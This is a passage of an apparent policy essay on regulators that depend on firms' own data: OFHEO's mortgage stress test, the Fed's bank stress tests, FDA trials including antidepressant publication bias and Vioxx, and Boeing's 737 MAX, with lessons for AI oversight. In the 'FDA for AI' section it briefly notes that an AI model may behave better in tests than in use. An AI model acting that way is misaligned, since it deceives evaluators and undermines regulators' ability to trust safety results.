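OFHEO estimated its model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. At the end of 2007, the model implied that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, but about 2.0% did. In 2008 the forecast was the same and the actual figure was 2.5%. Frame and colleagues fed the actual path of house prices into the model, so the unexpected housing crash does not explain the error. Borrowers' behaviour had changed. In the older data, someone who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly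 halved the forecast errors after 2006. Adding local unemployment and county house prices would have helped further, while credit scores and loan documentation made little difference.

The stress scenario was also mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in the region around Texas between 1984 and 1993, with a fall of 11% from peak to trough. National prices fell by almost 18% after 2006. Frame and colleagues do not blame the agency for this, since nobody had recorded a national fall of that size before, and a test severe enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it saved. They do criticise the timing, because prices in OFHEO's scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to go bad.

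The table shows when each version of the model would have projected losses above 0.45% of the loans, the legal minimum capital for guarantees.

| Version of the model | Passes 0.45% with OFHEO's house prices | Projected loss at the time of the rescue, with OFHEO's house prices | Passes 0.45% with the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
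| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO's own version gave no warning until the quarter when the companies collapsed. Better statistics alone would have given OFHEO less than a year of extra notice. The two years' notice in the last row would have required knowing in 2006 how far prices would fall, which nobody knew.

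Part of the reason is that the test covered only the loans that the companies already had and ignored those they would go on to make or guarantee. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the improved versions imply that the companies could have survived with no capital if the same crash had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. The omission was deliberate. In the 1990s policymakers had debated whether to include future business, and in 2002 the General Accounting Office advised against it because any assumption about loans that did not yet exist would be speculative. The omission suited the companies, but there is no sign that they were responsible for it.

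### Why OFHEO left its model alone

The 1992 law required OFHEO to put the test out for public comment, publish it, and make it specific enough for anyone with the data to apply. Mark Kinsey, the agency's acting director, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box" and that the companies must be able to anticipate their capital requirements. OFHEO therefore printed every equation and parameter in the government's official journal. It would have had to repeat the procedure to make any material change. Frame and colleagues argue that these requirements turned the test into a compliance exercise, reduced the agency's incentive to improve its model, and would have let the companies take on risks that the model captured poorly.

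The companies also had a great deal of political power, and spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, and Frame and colleagues describe it as chronically underfunded. While OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget authorisation for 2005 included a provision withholding money until its director was replaced. OFHEO therefore had good reason not to tighten a rule that both companies were comfortably meeting. Frame and colleagues infer this from the circumstances, not from any internal document giving OFHEO's reasons. If they are right, the companies influenced the result without writing any of the risk model, because their political power discouraged the regulator from changing it.

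### The Federal Reserve's test

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest American banking groups. Investors found the results credible, partly because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise the money privately. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, then made the test annual, and Congress wrote stress testing into law. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the rules now apply to banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets.

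Banks must give the Fed detailed data on their loans, securities, trading positions and income. The Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession, with paths for unemployment, house prices, share prices and other variables over nine quarters. It then runs its own models on the banks' data to project each bank's revenue and losses, and uses those to project its capital. The Fed therefore chooses the risks to test, supplies the method and judges the results, but it relies on the banks for data.

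Since 2020 the result has helped set a requirement called the stress capital buffer. Suppose a bank's core capital is 12% of its risk-weighted assets, and the Fed projects that it would fall to 9% at the worst point of the recession. The three-point fall, plus a year of planned dividends worth half a point, gives a buffer of 3.5%. The bank must hold this on top of the basic minimum of 4.5%. The buffer cannot be smaller than 2.5%. If this bank had $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and the Fed's models projected a fall one point deeper, it would need $5 billion more capital.

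### The Fed's projections and the banks' own

For several years, banks also published their own projections for the Fed's scenario. Since the imagined recession was the same, most of the difference between the banks' projections and the Fed's came from the models. Hirtle and Kovner (2014), in *Comparing Bank and Supervisory Stress Testing Projections*, added up the figures for 18 large banks in the 2013 test. The Fed projected a combined loss of $194 billion and the banks about $96 billion. The Fed expected higher loan losses in every category. Both expected losses on business loans to rise most, but for ordinary mortgages and commercial property, the Fed projected a considerable increase over recent losses, while the banks projected little or none.

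By 2015 the gap between the Fed's and the banks' projections had narrowed. *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the Fed projected a loss of about $200 billion and the banks projected $160 billion. But the gap in loan losses was about as wide as in 2013. Since 2014 it had shrunk for most consumer loans and grown for business loans.

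These figures show that the choice of modeller can change the projections by tens of billions of dollars, even with the scenario fixed. The pattern fits what researchers found about internal models, but it doesn't prove that the banks understated their losses by half in 2013, because the imagined recession never happened and nobody can say which projection was closer. In 2014 and 2015 the Fed projected more revenue before losses than the banks did, so it was not simply more pessimistic about everything. Some of the remaining gap in loan losses may also come from timing, because the Fed's models tend to recognise a loss earlier than a bank's accounts would.

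Convergence is not clearly good either. The Fed's results affected how it judged a bank's capital, so banks had a reason to imitate the Fed's models instead of building ones suited to their own business. The danger, which the New York Fed economists call "model monoculture", is that every bank and the supervisor will use much the same model and miss the same risks.

### Should the supervisor publish its model?

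Until recently the Fed described its models only in general terms. Banks objected that a formula they could not read determined how much capital they had to hold. They could not check it for mistakes, predict its results or see why their requirements rose and fell. The complaint is serious because regulators normally have to publish binding rules in draft and answer comments on them, and because a supervisor's model can be wrong, as OFHEO's was. Frame and colleagues could find out exactly why OFHEO's test failed only because the agency had published it in full.

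The case for keeping the model secret is that banks that can read it will arrange their business to suit it. Suppose that two kinds of loan would each lose 5% of their value in a recession, but the Fed's model projects 3% for one and 7% for the other. For a bank with equal amounts of each, the errors cancel and the projection of 5% is correct. If the bank can read the model, it can replace the loans projected to lose 7% with more of the others. Its projected loss then falls to 3%, but its true loss stays at 5%. The bank has falsified nothing, and the model has not changed. Other banks would have the same incentive, so they might all crowd into the same loans.

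But secrecy gives only partial protection. The New York Fed economists cite work by Glasserman and Tangirala, who argue that the Fed's projected loan losses for a given bank are predictable from one year to the next. A bank can therefore learn something about a hidden model from its results. Even without seeing the equations, a bank can also ask the Fed to reconsider those results. American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* reports a reduction after one such request.

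In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would revise the test, but industry groups sued that month anyway. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025), the plaintiffs included the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Bankers League and the Bank Policy Institute. Hintze (2026) summarises their complaint: the models were opaque and produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, largely shared the industry's view. In a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, she regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

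In October 2025 the Fed voted six to one to propose publishing its models every year, including their equations, variables and assumptions, and inviting comment on the scenarios and any material changes to the models. Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor in the supervision post, dissented. He had already opposed a proposal to average each bank's results over two years. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* quotes his warning that the reforms could turn the test into "an ossified exercise" that gave false comfort. His objection covers both problems that Frame and colleagues identify at OFHEO, where firms adapted to a published model and the supervisor found the model too laborious to change.

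OFHEO is imperfect evidence for that view because it was a weak agency regulating powerful companies, and it might not have updated a secret model either. The Fed funds itself from its own income and has many more economists. It could publish a model each year and still revise it, unless the comment process takes so long that reusing last year's model becomes easier.

The process did cause a delay in 2026. In February the Fed voted to keep every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented again, arguing that the predicted stagnation was "occurring today" and that the buffers would not reflect the banks' current risks. The Fed ran the 2026 test with largely unchanged models. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress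 test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the projected fall in the banks' combined capital was the smallest since 2020. New buffers would therefore probably have been lower on average, so the freeze did not obviously benefit the industry. But the buffers would also have stayed frozen if the test had uncovered a new danger.

The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public will be able to comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the averaging will start in 2028, so that it uses only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one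 that causes the larger loss will count. The Fed expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Bank groups welcomed the decision, but Barr said it would significantly weaken the test.

The estimate of one half is consistent with simple arithmetic. With a two-year average, the change in a bank's requirement is half the difference between its latest result and the one from two years earlier. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging. Averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank takes on more risk and its projected fall in capital goes from three points to five, the average rises only to four in the first year.

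Some critics would separate the test from the capital requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) describes Barr's proposal to do this and tailor capital more closely to each bank's condition. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. If the test did not set their capital, banks would have less reason to build their portfolios around it, but also less reason to worry about its results. The supervisor would need another basis for the capital requirement and would have to be willing to impose it.

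### What a supervisor needs to own a model

A supervisor that builds its own model still depends on firms for data. Fannie Mae originally reported capital above the legal minimum and far above the stress-test requirement. In 2005 OFHEO forced it to correct its accounts, and the corrected figures showed that its capital had been below the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003, and almost exactly equal to the stress-test requirement in 2003. A better mortgage model would not have caught this, because the error was in the capital figure that OFHEO compared with the model's result. A supervisor therefore needs the power to audit data as well as demand it. It must also know what to ask for. Credit scores, for instance, did not yet exist for the loans on which OFHEO built its model, and a supervisor that never revises its data requests will miss useful new measures.

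A supervisor that builds the model also needs staff who can rebuild it, and money that the firms' political allies cannot easily cut off. OFHEO had enough expertise to produce a test that economists admired in 2002, but it lacked the budget and independence to keep the test up to date. An AI regulator would face this problem sooner, because a model of mortgage defaults took years to become badly wrong and a model of what AI systems can do might take months. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts bank-style buffers to developers' internal use of AI, allows for this with a yearly review of what developers must report and an emergency route for adding new kinds of risk.

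A supervisor could keep the right to change its current model quickly, explaining the change afterwards, and still allow outside scrutiny by publishing its old models and its forecast errors. Outsiders could then find mistakes like those Frame and colleagues found, though a firm could still use the old versions to guess at the new one.

Finally, a supervisor should have more than one estimate. When the Fed and the banks disagreed about mortgages and commercial property in 2013, the Fed could see where to ask questions, whichever side was right. Even a crude rule can serve as a check. Between 2003 and 2007, OFHEO's stress test required Freddie Mac to hold capital of less than 2% of its assets, while the simple minimum set by Congress, with surcharges, required between 3% and 4.5%. If the stress test had been the only requirement, Freddie Mac could have held less than two-thirds as much capital,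 though even the simple minimum was too low to save the company.

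## Drug trials run by the companies that sell the drugs

The Federal Reserve runs its own models on the banks' data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States, leaves more of the work to companies. A company that wants to sell a drug designs the trials, pays for them and collects the results, so the FDA depends on it for nearly all the data. But the FDA doesn't have to accept the company's account of those data, because it sees the plan before a trial starts and the records of individual patients after it ends.

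### From the trial plan to the sale

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approach approval regulation. The firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next stage. Before giving a new drug to people, a company must send the FDA its results from animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a detailed plan for the trial, called a protocol. The FDA then has 30 days in which it can block the trial. Phase I trials test for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and effective in people with the disease.

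In the protocol, the company names a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the drug succeeds, and commits to a method for analysing it. If the company could choose the measure after seeing the results, it would often find one that favoured the drug. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking better than a placebo on any single measure. If the company tracked 20 unrelated measures and picked the best at the end, the chance would be about 40%.

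To get approval, the company submits a dossier that includes data on each patient in the main trials. The FDA's statisticians can rerun the company's analysis or do a different one. Inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the original medical records with what the company submitted. After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can demand further trials, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

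Companies have a strong reason to cooperate, because the FDA can refuse to approve the drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that new drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company will soon need the FDA's approval again. Advance review of protocols also helps with the problem in Dye's disclosure model, where a firm with bad news can look like one that never ran the test. The FDA has the protocol, so it knows a result should exist.

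Public registries are supposed to give everyone else the same knowledge. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required companies to register a trial in advance to have it published, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials.

### What companies published about antidepressants

A company must report all of its Phase II and III trials to the FDA to get a drug approved, but for a long time it could publish whichever ones it liked. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* recounts that the FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these appeared in journals. Most of the others either never appeared or appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded,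 when only about half had. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the benefit of every drug was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. The effect sizes in the table are the drug's average advantage over a placebo, in standard deviations.

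| | 12 older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | 4 newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Share of trials without a positive result that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration in journals | 32% | 21% |

One of the newer drugs, vilazodone, went on sale in 2011 after two successful trials and five failed ones. None of the failed trials appeared in a journal, so a doctor reading the journals would have seen only the two successes. The FDA saw the results of all seven trials and still approved the drug.

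Journals also prefer positive results, so the companies are not responsible for all of this. But that preference doesn't explain how the company reported two failed trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine. It combined them in a single article and didn't use the planned method to account for patients who had dropped out. The combined result was positive, and readers had to reach the fifth page of results to learn that each trial had failed.

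The newer figures are encouraging, though they cover only four drugs and only their benefits. The two most recently approved drugs showed no sign of selective publication. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared for the newer drugs as a group. They think registration probably helped, but that lawsuits and bad publicity may have too. The government has enforced the 2007 law weakly, leaving more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

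Similar patterns appear across medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. They did no worse on the standard checks of a trial's quality, so a reviewer relying on those checks would have missed the difference. An earlier edition also found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, but the 2017 estimate was too imprecise to confirm this.

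Some of the difference is to be expected even without bias, because companies pay for large trials mainly when earlier results look promising. This may also be why *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Comparisons with the FDA's files are stronger evidence because they involve two accounts of the same trial. Such files also showed that a well-known article on the painkiller Celebrex had left out unfavourable results. As *Reporting bias in medical research* describes, the article reported fewer stomach ulcers after six months, although its authors already had results for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage.

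### What companies tell investors about a rejection

When the FDA cannot approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. Until 2025 it usually kept these letters confidential while an application was pending, so investors and patients had to rely on whatever the company announced. In a BMJ study, FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. They divided the letters into 687 separate criticisms and found 93 of them (14%) in the press releases, according to RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*. For 18% of the letters the company issued no press release, and for another 21% the release contained none of the FDA's points, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

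A low overall percentage doesn't prove much, because a press release can't list every defect in a factory's paperwork. But companies also left out serious matters. They disclosed 15% of the criticisms about safety and 19 of the 32 demands for a new trial. In seven letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this in its press release. The companies had just received the letters, so they knew what they were leaving out.

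Companies disclose even less when the FDA refuses to review an application because it is too deficient. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the FDA's reasons.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old rejection letters and said that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons for rejecting their drugs. In September it promised to release future letters promptly. In *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warned companies that investors and courts could now compare their statements with the FDA's letters.

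Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports that the FDA suspended its policy of publishing the letters in April 2026, after lawyers for an unnamed drug company asked for a bigger role for companies and fuller removal of confidential information. The agency resumed publication in July. It restated its commitment in October, but by November it appeared to have stopped again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than industry opposition. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, who decided against publishing the letters because the agency lacked the staff to remove confidential material from them.

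### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx is a harder case for the FDA's system, because the drug stayed on sale for years even though the agency had much of the evidence of harm. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Its maker, Merck, ran a trial called VIGOR, hoping to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes the trial, which compared Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems, but the patients who took it had more heart attacks.

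In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results, which listed 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group when there had been 20. *Expression of Concern*, published in December 2005 by the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, disclosed that the other three were missing from the data they had received. An internal memo showed that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication. Merck replied that the cases had occurred after the cut-off date it had set in advance. Doctors who read only the journal were misinformed, but the FDA had received all 20 cases before the article appeared, and it put the full number on its website in February 2001.

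VIGOR had no placebo group, so it was disputed at the time whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The full data had five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But there were few heart attacks in the trial, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.7, and naproxen would then have needed to prevent only about 40%. Merck's theory that naproxen explained the difference was therefore unlikely but possible, and only a comparison with a placebo could settle the matter.

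*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that the FDA prepared two reports on the heart risk in February 2001, but required only new precautions on the label and no further safety trial. At the time, the FDA had little legal power to order a trial of a drug already on sale. Congress gave it that power in 2007.

Merck already had placebo comparisons from trials that tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from lawsuits to reconstruct how the company reported deaths in two of these trials. In April 2001 a Merck statistician counted deaths by the intention-to-treat method, which includes everyone who entered the trial, even those who stopped taking the drug. In July Merck sent the FDA a different count and concluded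 that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

| Count of deaths in the two trials | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 (3.2%) | 12 of 1,078 (1.1%) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 (2.7%) | 17 of 1,075 (1.6%) |
| Kronmal's later analysis of the complete data | 57 of 1,069 (5.3%) | 29 of 1,074 (2.7%) |

The July count seems to have used a different rule for each trial, and both rules narrowed the gap in deaths between the Vioxx and placebo groups. For the finished trial, Merck included deaths up to three months after the end, which raised the placebo group's total from three to eight and the Vioxx group's only from 13 to 14. For the ongoing trial, it left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment, which reduced the Vioxx deaths from 21 to 15 and left the placebo deaths at nine.

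Psaty and Kronmal note that counting only deaths during treatment may make a harm easier to detect if the danger ends when the patient stops taking the drug. But Merck's own plan for these trials had specified an intention-to-treat analysis of the safety data.

Even so, FDA staff saw a problem in the figures they had. In December 2001 they wrote to Merck about the excess deaths in the finished trial and asked if the safety monitoring board and ethics committees had considered whether the other trial should continue. Merck answered that the differences were small and most consistent with chance. It said the trial had no safety monitoring board, and that it hadn't given the data to the ethics committees because it saw no safety issue. A month earlier, Merck had circulated combined results from all three of its Alzheimer's trials in slides for an internal meeting. The risk of death on Vioxx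 was about 2.6 times as high by intention-to-treat and 2.4 times as high when counting only deaths during treatment, and neither result was likely to be chance.

The remaining trial continued for about two more years, during which 20 more patients died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis.

Kronmal got access to the files through his work for a lawyer suing Merck. KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* quotes a company lawyer saying that Merck had rebutted the allegations in court. A Merck spokesman had earlier called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" (Heinley, 2006, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*). The internal memo and slides are still unusually strong evidence. They show that Merck knew of a result that looked worse than the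 one it reported, but they can't show whether its scientists sincerely thought that worse result was a fluke.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that the safety board of a trial testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon had recommended stopping the trial because of heart problems. The trial had a placebo group, and its safety board was independent and had access to the results.

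### What the FDA's checks miss

A new drug may reach the market after trials with only a few thousand patients. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000. The FDA therefore relies on reports from doctors and patients after approval, but *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* cites an estimate that these reports miss more than 90% of serious reactions. Heart attacks are especially easy to miss because they are common anyway and a doctor has little reason to blame a painkiller for one.

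The FDA can also ask companies to keep studying a drug after approval, but companies are slower to comply once they have the permission they wanted. Of 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. These delays matter more when the FDA approves a drug based on a substitute measure such as tumour size, because only a later trial can show whether patients live longer.

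Few inspections take place, and Psaty and Kronmal note that these inspections tend to check data after a trial rather than protect patients during it. In November 2026 the FDA had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after losing many staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

Much of the FDA's money comes from drug companies. Since 1992 they have paid fees to have their applications reviewed, and these fees now cover most of the cost of the agency's drug programme. A company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency gets no direct reward for leniency. But Congress has to renew the system every five years, with the next deadline in September 2027, and the FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry before each renewal. This may make the FDA hesitate to antagonise the companies, much as OFHEO hesitated to antagonise Congress.

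### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

In 2023 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, urged Congress to create an FDA-like system for AI, and others have proposed licences for training or releasing frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell take the idea seriously but argue that drug regulation works under conditions that frontier AI mostly doesn't meet.

A drug company tests a molecule and then sells the same molecule, so results from past patients apply to future ones. An AI developer or its customers can change a model after the tests by training it further or connecting it to other software, which may give it new abilities. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product and which old results still count. The FDA also approves a drug for a particular disease, at particular doses, and can weigh the benefits against the harms for those patients. Doctors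 may prescribe it for something else, but their profession and the courts constrain them to some extent. A general-purpose model has no single use for which a regulator could judge its risks.

Carpenter and Ezell think the most important obstacle may be measurement. Doctors know how drugs damage the liver and can count the cases, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI model is to causing a catastrophe. Even if a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if it handled a million daily requests. A model may also behave better in a test than in use, a problem the FDA does not have with drug molecules.

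Drug trials can also reveal harms that nobody was looking for, because investigators record any serious illness a patient suffers. VIGOR, for example, was designed to study stomach problems but also found heart attacks. A test of an AI model's hacking ability, by contrast, will not reveal that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A risk that an AI developer leaves off its list is therefore more likely to be missing from the test results than a risk that a drug company overlooks.

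A drug trial is also hard to conceal because it needs clinics, ethics committees and many patients, whereas a developer can test a model on its own computers and tell nobody. Training a frontier model is easier to detect, because it takes so much computing power that data centre owners may notice. But approval before release might come too late. A failed drug can sit safely on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model, or its developer could use it internally.

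Some of these differences are less fixed than they look. Drug regulation created some of its own favourable conditions, for instance by giving experimental drugs a legal status that makes them easy to track. It also developed slowly. A 1906 law let the US government remove dangerous medicines only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI has one advantage over drugs, since a regulator with access to a model could repeat a developer's test within days, while a trial with thousands of patients would take much longer to repeat.

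*Certified Safe* (2024) accepts many of the difficulties but still calls for serious consideration of approval regulation, and says governments should do groundwork before applying it to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell would also let regulation develop through experiment, starting with lighter rules such as registration and reporting. They recognise the danger that the worst harms from AI might occur before regulators have learned enough to prevent them.

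A regulator could adopt some of the FDA's methods before it has the power to refuse approval. It could require developers to register each major safety test in advance, along with how they will analyze it and what result would count as dangerous, and then to hand over the raw results. This would make it harder for a developer to drop a bad result, as antidepressant makers did, or to change its counting method, as Merck did. But the register would include only tests that somebody had thought to require or that the developer had chosen to run.

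## The Boeing 737 MAX and the hazard left out of the safety assessment

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, had relied on Boeing's assessment of the software's hazards. Unlike the FDA, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees carry out some of the agency's duties. After the crashes, investigators obtained Boeing's internal messages and test records, which provide unusually clear evidence of how a regulator remained unaware of a hazard.

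### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

A manufacturer can't sell a new aircraft model in the United States until the FAA certifies that it meets safety rules. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to qualified employees of the manufacturer, known as authorised representatives (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Boeing pays its representatives, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they check a design. The FAA delegates because these employees know the product and it doesn't have enough staff to examine every part itself. It has done so for more than 50 years, and other countries' aviation authorities also delegate.

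The FAA's rules set how unlikely a failure must be, depending on how much harm it would do. Boeing identifies what could fail in each system, rates how severe each failure would be, runs the tests and writes up the results in a system safety assessment. The FAA decides whether to issue the certificate, but authorised representatives make many of the findings behind that decision.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any particular finding. The committee's Democratic staff alone wrote the House report, though they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

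### From a rare manoeuvre to ordinary flight

The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), the nose tended to pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew manoeuvre that passengers would not normally experience. The FAA could have refused certification because of this, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

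Boeing had to consider what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure, which makes the crew's job significantly harder, may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major.

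That rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. Suppose a faulty sensor triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crew in 100 reacts too slowly to save the aircraft. The result would be one crash every 10 million flight hours, 100 times the permitted rate. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to react in time.

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". This was a good reason to test more pilots, though one slow response isn't enough to estimate how often airline crews would fail. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA,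 airlines or their pilots, and Boeing said no rule required it to.

In March 2016 Boeing expanded MCAS to correct the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. The software had previously activated only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound), but it could now activate from Mach 0.2, which covered nearly all of an ordinary flight, including around take-off and landing. It could also move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the danger did not grow in the same proportion. But MCAS moved it by about 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot would have about 1.1 degrees to correct after four seconds and the full 2.5 after 10.

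Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures after this change. It also had not used a simulator to test how pilots would cope with the combined effects of the failures that could set off MCAS. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In 2015, an authorised representative asked whether this made MCAS vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Something close to this happened in both crashes, with MCAS activating more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

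Boeing had therefore considered accidental activation of MCAS, but in a milder form. Its failure analysis left out the hazard that existed after the redesign, when one faulty sensor could activate a more powerful MCAS at low altitude while other alarms distracted the crew. A regulator reading Boeing's list of hazards could have found an entry for MCAS and wrongly concluded that Boeing had covered this danger.

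### What simulator training would have cost

Boeing wanted airlines that already flew the 737 NG to buy the MAX instead of a rival Airbus model, and cheap pilot training was one of the MAX's attractions. With the FAA's Level B training, pilots could learn the differences between the two Boeing models on a computer in a few hours, whereas Level D would have required time in a full-flight simulator. Simulators cost millions of dollars, and airlines lose revenue while their pilots are training.

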